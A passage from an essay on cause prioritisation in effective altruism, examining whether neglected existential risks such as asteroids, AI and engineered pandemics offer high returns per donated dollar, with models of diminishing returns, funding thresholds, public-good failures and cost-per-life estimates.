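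With limits of $1 million and $10 billion, there are four tenfold steps, and each adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Spending $10 million gives a 25% chance, $100 million gives 50%, and $1 billion gives 75%. An extra dollar raises the chance 100 times as much at $10 million as at $1 billion. The logarithm comes entirely from the donor's ignorance of how the problem works, so a donor who learns how it works should stop using it.

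Most donors arrive after some work has failed. If spending z has not solved the problem, every difficulty up to z is ruled out, and the chance of success per extra dollar becomes 1 ÷ (z ln(y/z)). A problem that has already absorbed $10 million has three tenfold steps left, while one that has absorbed $1 billion has only one, which now carries all the remaining probability. The advantage of the less funded problem therefore falls from 100 times to about 33. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, another reasonable starting assumption, under which the advantage would stay at 100 times, about three times as large.

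In these formulas, z is the total ever spent on the problem. Comparisons of causes normally use annual spending, which is easier to find. A problem that researchers worked on for decades and then abandoned would look neglected if judged by annual spending, even though its z would be large.

Cotton-Barratt doesn't apply the model to work such as handing out bednets against malaria, where donors know roughly what each extra net achieves. He also notes that researchers will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so he treats an earlier solution as the main benefit of extra funding. A donor to vaccine research can take credit for the people the vaccine saves in the years gained, but not for everyone it ever protects.

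Cotton-Barratt has a separate argument for research fields, which contain many problems. If a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, with similar benefits from each problem, then the three groups cost about $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion in total. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before and does about the same amount of good, which roughly fits a logarithmic curve.

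This works only if difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not usually more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. It depends less on researchers choosing problems well. Cotton-Barratt made a simple model of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, in which researchers knew nothing about the problems and worked on all of them equally. The return on an additional unit of effort after 1,000 units was about a quarter of the return after 200, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give.

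Cotton-Barratt's first evidence from real fields comes from Nicholas Rescher's book *Scientific Progress* (1978). Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a similar pattern.

This is weak support for the claim that a dollar does exactly 100 times as much in a field with a hundredth of the money. The examples show that the pattern occurs but don't show how often, and Cotton-Barratt admits that the drug figures may have other causes. The examples also come from large, established fields, and he expects the approximation to fail near the beginning and end of a field. One study he cites compared the number of leading contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic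 relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. If progress grows with the square root of funding, a field with a hundredth of the money returns only ten times as much per dollar. Work on existential risk was a new field when Tallinn and Karnofsky took it up.

Even whether returns are rising or falling can depend on the unit used. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which looks like a steep fall in returns. But a chip now holds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds tens of thousands of times more than before. A donor who cares about the number of lives saved, and not the percentage change in an index, needs to know which of these two trends a field resembles.

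More generally, returns should eventually fall because there is a limit to how much good donors can do. A donor may find a way to save a life for $100, but there can't be a trillion dollars' worth of such opportunities, because that would save more people than exist. Likewise, nobody can push the probability of extinction below zero. But this reasoning applies only at very large scales, so a donor can't use it to predict whether the eleventh million dollars will do less good than the tenth.

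### Two different curves

With diminishing returns, each additional dollar spent in a field achieves less than the one before it. This alone doesn't show that the next dollar achieves more in a small field than in a large one, because returns in the two fields may start at different levels or fall at different rates.

Suppose that k is still 10 for the disease with $1 billion a year but only 0.05 for the disease with $10 million. Returns diminish for both, but the next dollar solves twice as much of the first disease (10/1,000,000,000 of a percentage point) as of the second (0.05/10,000,000 of a percentage point). The donor should therefore choose the first, even though it already has 100 times the funding.

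The size of a problem also affects how much an extra dollar achieves. A billion dollars may be plenty for a problem that needs $2 billion but is very little for one that needs $1 trillion. Larger problems have more tasks at every level of difficulty, so it takes longer to use up the easy ones.

Defenders of the framework can answer that it already includes tractability, and that a hundredfold difference in funding is hard to overturn. The neglected problem would rank lower only if its importance times its tractability were less than a hundredth of the other problem's. This is a fair reply if donors can measure tractability. In practice they often can't, and in one set of 80,000 Hours' ratings the solvability scores hardly varied between problems. If raters give nearly every problem the same score because they don't know the answer, funding totals determine much of the ranking. Other funders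 may also have held back for good reason, in which case neglected problems would tend to be less tractable.

### Thresholds and increasing returns

In some causes, early money achieves very little. A referendum campaign has to pay for staff, advertising and lists of voters, and if it ends with 49% of the vote, the law doesn't change. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine, so the problem was completely neglected by the usual measure. But increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and delivered it to billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a large difference.

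In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, the philosopher Antonin Broi argues that critics of effective altruism should target assumptions such as diminishing returns and easy early gains. He accepts that donors may try to do the most good, but questions whether researchers should take these assumptions for granted when the aim is to change institutions.

*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a farmer who wants to clear heavy rocks from her land. One person can't move a rock, but two can. The first worker adds nothing, and adding the second gets the rock moved, although both work equally hard. If the farmer tried one worker, saw no result and concluded that another would be equally useless, she would never clear the field. She has to compare the cost and output of whole teams.

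Efforts to change a social custom can show little benefit until enough people have abandoned it. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet would find it hard to marry while everyone else kept the custom. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the practice ended within a generation. An evaluator who measured the benefit per dollar early in a campaign against footbinding would have found almost none, and would have been wrong to expect the same from later dollars.

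Côté and Steuwer divide the credit in such cases using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have arrived. Each of the two workers arrives second in half the possible orders, so each gets credit for half a rock. Côté and Steuwer think the method is right in principle but needs far more information than donors to aid and development ever have. They remain sympathetic to effective altruism but conclude that its methods for picking the best charities are less precise than donors would like.

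A funding threshold greatly changes the earlier example. Suppose the cause with $10 million a year achieves nothing until its funding reaches $50 million a year, which solves 10% of the problem and saves 10,000 lives. Above $50 million, returns follow the original curve. The cause with $1 billion is unchanged.

| Extra money from one donor | Lives saved in the $10 million cause | Lives saved in the $1 billion cause |
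|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | about 10 |
| $39 million | 0 | about 380 |
| $40 million | 10,000 | about 390 |

A donor with $40 million should still choose the neglected cause, where each life saved costs $4,000. But a donor with $1 million who acts alone would do much better in a field that has just passed its threshold, where the next life saved costs about $5,000, even though that field already gets five times as much money.

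She may still have a reason to give to the neglected cause, because she doesn't know how much others will give. Suppose she thinks their total is equally likely to be any amount between $10 million and $60 million. Her $1 million then has a 1 in 50 chance of carrying the total past the threshold. A 1 in 50 chance of saving 10,000 lives is 200 lives in expectation, which again works out at $5,000 each. Ordinary marginal reasoning works again because, given her uncertainty, each extra dollar slightly raises the chance of reaching the threshold.

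But this reply depends on other donors giving too. If she is certain that nobody else will, her gift has no chance of pushing the total over the threshold. Long-standing neglect of a cause with a threshold can therefore count against a small gift, because it is some evidence that the rest of the money will never come. A donor like Moskovitz or Tuna, who could pay for the whole step, would find the same neglect attractive.

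How common such thresholds are is an empirical question. Politics may be a less clear example than it seems, since research on lobbying and campaign spending suggests that returns usually diminish there too. But charities lack one mechanism that limits increasing returns in business. A firm whose costs fall as it grows can expand, undercut its rivals and take over the market until the savings run out. A charity in the same position has to persuade donors that it will do better with more money, and many donors don't choose charities that way, so some charities may stay too small for years.

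One response is to replace neglectedness in the formula with leverage, a term for how existing work affects the value of additional work. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder did this, according to the EA Forum. Leverage can be high in a crowded field if earlier work makes later work more productive. The revised formula covers constant and increasing returns as well as diminishing ones, but donors can't determine leverage from a list of budgets.

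### Where a problem begins and ends

Governments and charities spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, according to *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*. Only a small part of this goes to preparing for a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun and harvests fail. The group ALLFED studies foods that people could produce without sunlight. A donor who ruled out nuclear war because it already has too many funders would miss ALLFED, though its work could prevent many deaths by starvation.

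The essay proposes that donors measure the neglectedness of solutions instead of problems. Effective altruists already do this in some cases. Rich countries give nearly $200 billion a year in development aid, so global poverty is hardly neglected, but GiveWell still found cheap ways to save lives by looking at particular programmes such as bednets. Coefficient Giving takes a similar view. It has found that the first dollars in a truly neglected field are especially effective, but it also funds work in crowded fields that are important enough, because a donor with expertise can often find specific places where more money would help.

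Searching for neglected solutions can mislead donors, because any idea can look neglected if it is described narrowly enough. The essay's other main example was climate change, where it named protecting rainforests as an effective approach that only a few organisations pursued. One reader replied that natural solutions of this kind are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. Another reader, who worked in biotechnology, described a company that used an unusual kind of molecule in its medical tests. The company had almost no competitors making tests with that molecule, but a great many making medical tests.

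Broad categories are still useful for long-term planning because, according to a reply to the essay, the best solution within a cause is likely to change over time. A funder can apply the three factors to global health, to malaria, to bednets, or to the nets for one village, but will get a different answer for neglectedness at each level.

How neglected a cause looks depends as much on what it is compared with as on where its borders are drawn. Almost any cause looks underfunded next to a richer one, or next to the cost of solving it completely. Open Philanthropy estimates that American shelters raise about $431 for each cat or dog they take in, while groups that campaign for farm animals in the United States raise about one cent per animal farmed. That gap suggests neglect only to a donor who thinks a chicken's suffering matters. For a practical decision, the useful comparison is between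 causes the donor might fund.

### The hidden zero problem

A charity can have excellent returns and still have no use for a particular donor's money. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, divide the effect of a donation into three factors of their own:

(change in good ÷ change in activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in budget) × (change in budget ÷ change in donation).

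Charity evaluators tend to study the first two factors. For a charity that distributes bednets, these are the lives saved per net and the nets bought per dollar. The last factor is whether a $1,000 donation makes the charity's budget $1,000 larger, and donors can easily assume that it does.

Suppose a charity can use $20 million this year. Small donors have given $5 million, and a large foundation plans to cover the rest at the end of December. If someone now gives another $1,000, the foundation will pay $1,000 less. The charity still has $20 million and buys the same number of nets, so the last factor is zero. Because the factors are multiplied, the product is also zero, however many lives each net saves.

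The donor's gift still leaves the foundation with an extra $1,000. If the foundation spends this on another good project, she has in effect paid for that project instead. If it leaves the money in its endowment for decades, her gift may do very little. Budolfson and Spears warn that a donation could even do harm, for example if the money it frees goes to something damaging.

The last factor can also exceed one. If governments would have given nothing to the nuclear fuel bank without Buffett's matching terms, each dollar he gave added three dollars to its budget.

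A field's total funding does not show whether a new donation would merely replace money that another donor would have given. Small donors should worry about this in neglected fields, where a single foundation may provide most of the money. A small donor can reduce the risk by asking the foundation what it plans to fund, or by funding work it has decided not to support. The foundation has less to worry about if no larger donor would step in to fund the same work.

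### A cheap first screen

A donor who can estimate directly how much good a dollar does doesn't also need to know how neglected the problem is. Britain's National Health Service is willing to pay up to £20,000 (about $25,000 at the time) for an additional year of healthy life. GiveWell once estimated that bednets saved a child's life for about $7,500, which would buy less than four months of healthy life at the British rate. A donor can tell from these figures that bednets are the better use of money, without knowing how much anyone else spends on either.

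The same objection applies to the formula. Its units cancel to leave good done per dollar, so anyone who knows all three factors already knows the answer. Splitting the estimate into three helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and often two of them are. Researchers can usually find out how many people a problem kills and roughly how much others spend on it, even when they have no idea what a new grant would achieve.

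Open Philanthropy's health team used the factors this way in 2024, treating them as substitutes for a cost-effectiveness estimate where a direct one was too difficult or too prone to error. To measure neglectedness, staff counted the kinds of spending they might fund themselves, and usually left out private investment and basic research. The team compared seven health problems, and the last column below adds spending per death to that comparison.

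| Problem | Deaths a year | Philanthropy and aid a year | Spending per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.9 million | about $10 billion | about $11,000 |
| Malaria | 0.6 million | about $2.5 billion | about $4,200 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.2 million | about $2 billion | about $1,700 |
| Pesticide suicide | 0.1 million | under $5 million | under $50 |
| Lead exposure | 0.9 million | $10–15 million | $11–17 |
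| Air pollution in India | 1.7 million | $10–20 million | $6–12 |
| Alcohol | 2.4 million | $5–10 million | $2–4 |

If returns are logarithmic and the problems are equally tractable, these figures imply that a dollar prevents thousands of times as many deaths from alcohol as from HIV. That isn't credible without further evidence. People who enjoy drinking and companies that sell alcohol may resist new restrictions, while HIV has effective drugs. HIV deaths are also lower partly because donors spend $10 billion a year on it. Still, the table shows that four of the seven problems get very little money for their size, so they deserve a closer look.

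This screen doesn't need precise inputs. Estimates of annual deaths from lead range from 900,000 to 5.5 million, a factor of about six. Malaria receives more than 200 times as much spending per death as lead, so lead passes the screen on any of these estimates.

The closer look has to consider tractability. Open Philanthropy found that many causes fall in a vague middle range on this measure. For lead, it could cite progress in Bangladesh, where some traders brightened turmeric with a pigment containing lead. Researchers tested market samples and worked with suppliers, and the government fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021.

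After choosing a cause, Open Philanthropy compares the estimated return on individual health grants with a minimum standard. In 2021 that standard was equivalent to one additional year of healthy life per $100. Money would therefore go to a crowded cause with several projects that met the standard rather than to a neglected cause with none.

Donors to existential risk can use the same first screen, but they then have much less evidence to work with, because they can't test samples before and after a grant to see whether extinction has become less likely. Their case therefore relies more on neglectedness than the case for funding work on lead does, and the reasons others have stayed away matter more to them.

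## Why a problem this large would be left underfunded

A donor who finds a neglected problem has to ask why nobody else has funded it, just as an investor has to ask why a share is selling for half of what it seems to be worth. Other investors may have overlooked the share, or they may know something about the company that she doesn't. Likewise, neglect is a sign of opportunity only if the problem is neglected for reasons unrelated to its importance or tractability.

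The chance that a neglected problem is tractable depends on why funders passed it over. Suppose there are 100 problems, 50 tractable and 50 hopeless. If well-informed funders take up 40 of the tractable ones and, by mistake, 5 of the hopeless ones, 10 tractable and 45 hopeless problems remain, so a neglected problem has only about an 18% chance of being tractable. If funders instead choose for reasons unrelated to tractability, such as whether the people who benefit can pay, the chance is still 50%.

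Premise 4, that others neglect existential risk for reasons unrelated to its merits, therefore depends on identifying such reasons. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, offers several in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on the economics of human extinction. His central claim is that extra effort to reduce the risk benefits society far more than it benefits whoever pays for it.

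### Benefits that nobody can sell

Protection from extinction is a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for anyone else.

Suppose a project costs 3 and gives each of ten countries a benefit of 1. The total benefit is 10, so the project is well worth doing. But a country that pays for it alone spends 3 to gain 1, while a country that lets another pay gains 1 for nothing. Each does best by waiting, and if all ten wait, the project never happens. The same is true of any project that costs more than 1 and less than 10.

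Countries can avoid this by cooperating. If all ten share the cost, each pays 0.3 and comes out 0.7 ahead. Four countries could pay 0.75 each and still gain, even if the other six paid nothing. A country big enough to receive more than 3 of the 10 units of benefit would gain by paying for everything itself. Free-riding therefore makes underfunding likely, but it is a weaker explanation when one large country would gain from funding a project alone.

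An impartial donor counts all ten benefits, so she values the project at 10 for a cost of 3. She may do better by offering slightly more than 2, because one country would then gain by paying the rest. But if four countries were about to agree to fund the project anyway, her money would only replace theirs.

Future people cannot take part in such agreements. As Leigh points out, they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay the living to protect them. Suppose the project also gives a benefit of 10 to each of nine later generations, which raises its total value to 100. Ten perfectly cooperative countries that considered only their own living citizens would still refuse to pay 11 for it.

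This explanation appeals only to someone who gives moral weight to future people. Even then it is incomplete, because many living people care about their descendants. It also doesn't explain why the living do so little to protect themselves, since Leigh cites some estimates that their own safety would justify spending far more.

In his other economic explanation, Leigh expects firms to invest more in dangerous capability, which raises the probability of extinction, than in defensive capacity, which lowers it. A firm can sell a more powerful AI model, but if it discovers how to make such models safe, the discovery also protects its rivals' customers and people not yet born, most of whom will never pay for it. Leigh compares this with being better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe. He sees the same imbalance in biotechnology, where researchers can use the same tools to design a vaccine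 or a pathogen.

### Why share prices give no warning

Peter Thiel, then running a hedge fund, argued in "The Optimistic Thought Experiment" (Hoover Institution, 2008) that share prices would not reflect the risk of a catastrophe, even if one were likely. An investor who bets on the end of the world loses the bet and misses everyone else's gains if the world survives, and has nothing to buy with her winnings if it ends. A fund manager likewise gains nothing by thinking about nuclear war, since there would be no funds to manage afterwards.

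Thiel's category is wider than existential risk because it includes any collapse that stops free markets from working, such as a descent into fascism or anarchy. He illustrated the effect on prices with a share that will be worth $100 if globalisation succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is 1 in 10, the share's expected value is $10, but it is worth $100 in every future in which investors survive. An investor who pays $50 and sees the world collapse has lost money that would have been worthless anyway. Thiel asked whether it might make sense to pay any price up to $100. If so, an investor who thinks collapse is 90% likely and one who thinks it is 10% likely could pay the same price, and nobody could tell from the price how great the danger is.

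Insurance premiums are no better as a warning of global catastrophe, because an insurer that charges too little for the risk still keeps its premiums in every future in which it survives. Thiel noted that Warren Buffett had moved much of Berkshire Hathaway's portfolio into insurance. After an attack like 11 September 2001, insurers could raise their premiums. After a nuclear bomb, the government would probably rescue them or cancel the policies, and after something much worse there might be nobody left to make a claim.

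The share example assumes the investor has no better use for her $50. She could spend it now, and if many people expected a collapse soon and did the same, savings would fall and interest rates would probably rise. Thiel did think the danger affects prices, and he suggested that the extreme valuations of recent years might be an indirect sign of how narrow the path to a good future was. Marginal Revolution's *Peter Thiel on the Great Bubble* (2008) likewise concluded that small, shifting chances of total collapse were distorting prices to an unprecedented degree. On this view, fear can push some prices up, which makes them a poor measure of danger.

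The essay's larger theory is that almost every financial bubble since 1720 came from misjudging how likely globalisation was to succeed. Casnocha (2008), in *Peter Thiel’s Optimistic Thought Experiment*, recommended the essay but admitted that he still couldn't follow this part after two readings. Thiel warned that nobody can test such a thought experiment, because the world has only one history. The point about betting on doomsday doesn't depend on the theory of bubbles.

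Whether markets price in a catastrophe depends on its size. One reader of AVC's *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, a venture investor's post about the essay, objected that markets must price disasters that people survive. A pandemic that killed 5% of humanity would leave stock exchanges open and make the owners of a vaccine company rich, so investors have good reason to think about it.

A calm stock market therefore gives donors little evidence against an existential risk, and no trader will fund prevention in order to win a bet. Calm prices aren't evidence that the risk is large either, since prices would be just as calm if it were negligible. Investors can still gain from preventing a catastrophe. Someone with $100 billion who cuts the chance of collapse by a hundredth of a percentage point raises the expected value of her fortune by $10 million, so she has a selfish reason to pay for the work if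 it costs less than that. If it costs more, the ordinary public-good problem is enough to explain why she doesn't.

Thiel wrote that in any twenty-first century that humanity survives, there should be a valuable industry defending against destructive technology, and he blamed its absence on short-sighted venture capitalists. If he was right, investors may eventually fund some of this work without help from donors. Leigh's account gives a reason to doubt this, because a company can't easily charge for lowering everyone's chance of extinction the way it can charge for guarding a customer's building.

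### Precedent, politics and reputation

Insurers can price fire cover, and governments can decide how many firefighters to employ, because they know that about 1 house in 300 has a fire each year. Nobody has a comparable record for extinction. Leigh thinks policymakers may therefore underestimate the risk, although a lack of data could just as well lead them to overestimate it. He also thinks this lack of data helps explain why economists have written so little about extinction, since their tools suit risks they can price and changes within a familiar range.

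However, precedents don't guarantee preparation. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika showed that a new disease could spread quickly, but in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests. Leigh attributes this to politics. A government has something to show for money it spends responding to a visible crisis, but nothing to show for money it spends preventing one. Voters also have little reason to study remote dangers, because a single vote hardly affects those dangers.

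People who warn of catastrophe also risk looking like cranks. Thiel compared them to the speakers in London's Hyde Park and said that investors who predicted doom had been wrong for so long that they had lost most of their money and their audience. Karnofsky heard that some AI researchers avoided MIRI's questions for fear of looking unserious. A physicist can spend a career failing to make fusion power work and keep her colleagues' respect, but she may lose it by working on a problem they don't recognise.

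Fear of ridicule is a less convincing explanation for underfunding than free-riding, because ridicule depends partly on a problem's merits. Most predictions of doom have been wrong, so ridicule of a new one is some evidence against it, even if fear of ridicule also keeps good researchers away from real dangers.

The reason a problem is neglected affects what a donor should fund. If the people who benefit have no votes or money, somebody may have to fund the work indefinitely. If officials simply haven't noticed the problem, a small grant that brings it to their attention could be enough to end the neglect.

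### Cheap for a reason

An imaginary threat to humanity would be neglected for all these reasons too. Countries would leave it to one another, its future victims would have no vote, firms would earn nothing from preventing it, and people who believed in it would look like cranks. These explanations therefore only stop neglect from counting against a cause. In the example of the 100 problems, they bring the donor's estimate from 18% back to 50%, and she needs other evidence to raise it further.

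A simpler explanation is that the low funding is justified. Experts may have considered the risk and judged it small, or they may have found nothing useful to do about it.

A donor can test this by checking whether experts have ever studied the problem, as Karnofsky did for AI. A donor can also look at what happened when a danger that had gone unfunded for years received money.

### Asteroids

The astronomer Tim Spahr recalls in NASA JPL's *Ten Thousandth Near-Earth Object Unearthed in Space* that finding an asteroid near the Earth was rare when he began searching in 1992. Scientists already understood the danger. A NASA report that year estimated that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across could kill a quarter of the world's population.

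Congress asked for an asteroid search programme in 1994, in the week that a comet struck Jupiter. NASA set up a committee to plan one, but the astronomer David Morrison recalls on SpaceRef that the agency effectively rejected the committee's recommendations in 1995. In 1998 Congress set the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across by 2008. NASA was close to that goal by 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). By September 2011 astronomers had found 911 of an estimated 981, or 93%, and none of those found threatened the Earth in the next few centuries.

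The search for near-Earth objects showed that the danger of an impact was much smaller than earlier estimates had suggested. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) reports that the estimated chance of a catastrophic impact in the next century fell from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000. According to figures that GiveWell (2013) collected, expected deaths fell from about 1,000 a year to fewer than 100.

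If astronomers had found an asteroid on course for the Earth, people would have had time to try to deflect it or prepare for it. Newberry assumes at least a 1 in 20 chance that a warning would avert the damage. NASA later tested deflection in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos, which slightly changed its orbit, as the science writer Philip Ball describes.

The early work had cost only about $70 million by 2013, although that figure may leave out some expenses. With a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact, 1.9 billion expected deaths if one occurred, and a 1 in 20 chance of averting them, the work saved 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $3,700 each. Newberry's own figure is $31,600 per life, because it uses the $600 million that the programme had cost by about 2020. Most of that money arrived after astronomers had found nearly all the large asteroids.

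Returns then fell steeply. Newberry puts the cost of removing the remaining risk at about $75,000 per life, but this calculation leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning would help. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life.

Free-riding doesn't explain why the search started so late. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If they would also have accounted for 4% of the deaths, the early survey saved about 760 American lives in expectation, at roughly $90,000 each. Government programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million, so the United States had ample reason to pay for the whole survey itself.

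Politics explains more of the delay, at least for smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money to do it. For the next five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. By 2019 it was spending about $150 million a year on defence against asteroids, 40 times as much as in 2009.

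Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the arguments for the asteroid search had not changed since 2005. A National Research Council report helped raise the budget in 2010, but two of the large increases came when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Congress later began to fund the deflection test, probably because the Maryland laboratory that ran it had no other planetary missions coming up. The meteor that injured many people in Russia in February 2013 can't explain the increase that followed, because the White House had already settled its budget request.

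More money did not quickly complete NASA's search for near-Earth asteroids. The agency's inspector general reported in *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* that after a tenfold budget increase, NASA had still found only about 10% of those above 140 metres. By January 2019, it had found 40%.

Asteroids are a good example of a danger that was underfunded for reasons unrelated to how real or tractable it was. They are a weaker example for private donors, because governments did most of the work. When GiveWell reviewed the cause in 2013, NASA and Congress were already paying attention, and the main opportunity for private funding was a $450 million space telescope that the non-profit B612 Foundation wanted to build. Asteroids are also unusually easy to measure.

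Newberry estimates that comets pose about as much risk as the remaining asteroids, yet astronomers have searched almost entirely for asteroids. Comets are extremely difficult to detect except during the small part of their orbit that they spend near the Sun. A donor who noticed how little anyone spends on finding comets would be wrong to assume that other funders had overlooked them.

### Artificial intelligence

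Most of the early technology donors funded work on AI risk, where the claim that experts judge the risk small is hard to maintain. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% or 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance above 10%. These aren't firm estimates, since the answers vary with the wording and AI researchers have no record of forecasting such events. But researchers who had examined the danger and dismissed it would have given much lower figures.

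It is much less clear that money can reduce the risk. Only 20% of the researchers gave at least even odds that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's decisions. Leigh lists work that could help, including research on giving AI systems the right goals, testing them before release and monitoring them afterwards, but he doubts any of it would be enough by itself.

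Astronomers could count the asteroids they had found and estimate how many were left, so NASA could see what its spending achieved. Nobody can make a similar count for AI. Leigh also warns that in AI, as in biology, technologies that strengthen defence may strengthen offence. A donor might then not know whether a grant had lowered the risk or raised it.

Some governments have begun to pay for some of this work, despite the incentive to let others do so. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of AI safety institutes that cooperate on research and testing. Their involvement makes it harder to argue that everyone had considered the problem and found it hopeless. But governments can also fund work that achieves nothing, and the institutes, like private donors, have no tally of results to check.

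## How large the stakes are

Donors cannot observe whether a grant prevented extinction, so they have to estimate how much it lowers the risk and multiply that by what extinction would destroy. If only people alive today count, the loss is about 8 billion lives. If future people count too, the loss may be a 25-digit number of lives. The stakes are very large either way, as premise 3 requires, but a donor choosing between existential risk and malaria needs to know how large they are.

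### From Parfit to longtermism

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war or between the two wars, and he expected most people to choose the first. With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and killing everyone would add only about 80 million deaths.

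Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater. The survivors of a 99% war could eventually rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, so killing the last 1% would also prevent nearly all the lives people might ever live. Someone who counts only deaths can disagree without contradicting herself. The comparison shows what follows from caring about future lives, but doesn't prove that anyone should.

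In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to count those lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10^13 stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

Although developing technology more slowly would lose some of the future's potential value, Bostrom advised utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, to put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that value, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much expected value as a delay of 10 million years.

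Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger claim that effects on the far future (say, more than 100 years from now) are the most important feature of our actions today. A donor can be a longtermist without accepting that claim or believing Bostrom's scenario of settled galaxies.

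### Asteroids and pathogens

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, calculated what asteroid defence would cost per life-year, meaning one extra year of life for one person. He put the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million, and supposed that a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would halve it. He also supposed that 10 billion people would otherwise go on living for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That future contains 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, so the system saves

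1.6 × 10^16 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 8 billion life-years

in expectation, at $2.50 each.

Only one of these inputs, the frequency of large impacts, comes from measurement. The halving, the price and the length of the future are assumptions, and the length of the future matters most. If humanity had only another 1,000 years, the same system would cost $4,000 per life-year.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed the same future when assessing biological risks. They had no equivalent of an asteroid catalogue to start from, and estimated the chance of extinction in three ways.

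In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.

For another estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with a risk assessment of American laboratory research on dangerous viruses, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

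For their last method, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past violence. Biological and chemical attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern held for far deadlier attacks, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks this deadly would lead to extinction. They made a similar calculation for wars.

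Millett and Snyder-Beattie based their cost figure, about $250 billion for a century of protection, on a World Bank estimate of what it takes to bring every country's health systems up to international standards. The World Bank expected this to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

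| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with future benefits discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

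The figures for the cost of health systems, the record of attacks and, more loosely, the rate of laboratory accidents are based on data. But nobody has observed how often a terrible pandemic causes human extinction, or how much improving hospitals would reduce the chance of one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The last column applies discounting, which gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives, so distant generations count for almost nothing. Millett and Snyder-Beattie take $100,000 as a reasonable price for a year of healthy life in a rich country. After discounting, biosecurity costs less than that only under the survey's estimate. Without future people, the case for biosecurity therefore depends on guesses made by some of the participants at a 2008 conference.

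### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with spending on bednets, which they estimate saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They look for work that does far more good per dollar, and whether any does depends heavily on how many people the future will contain.

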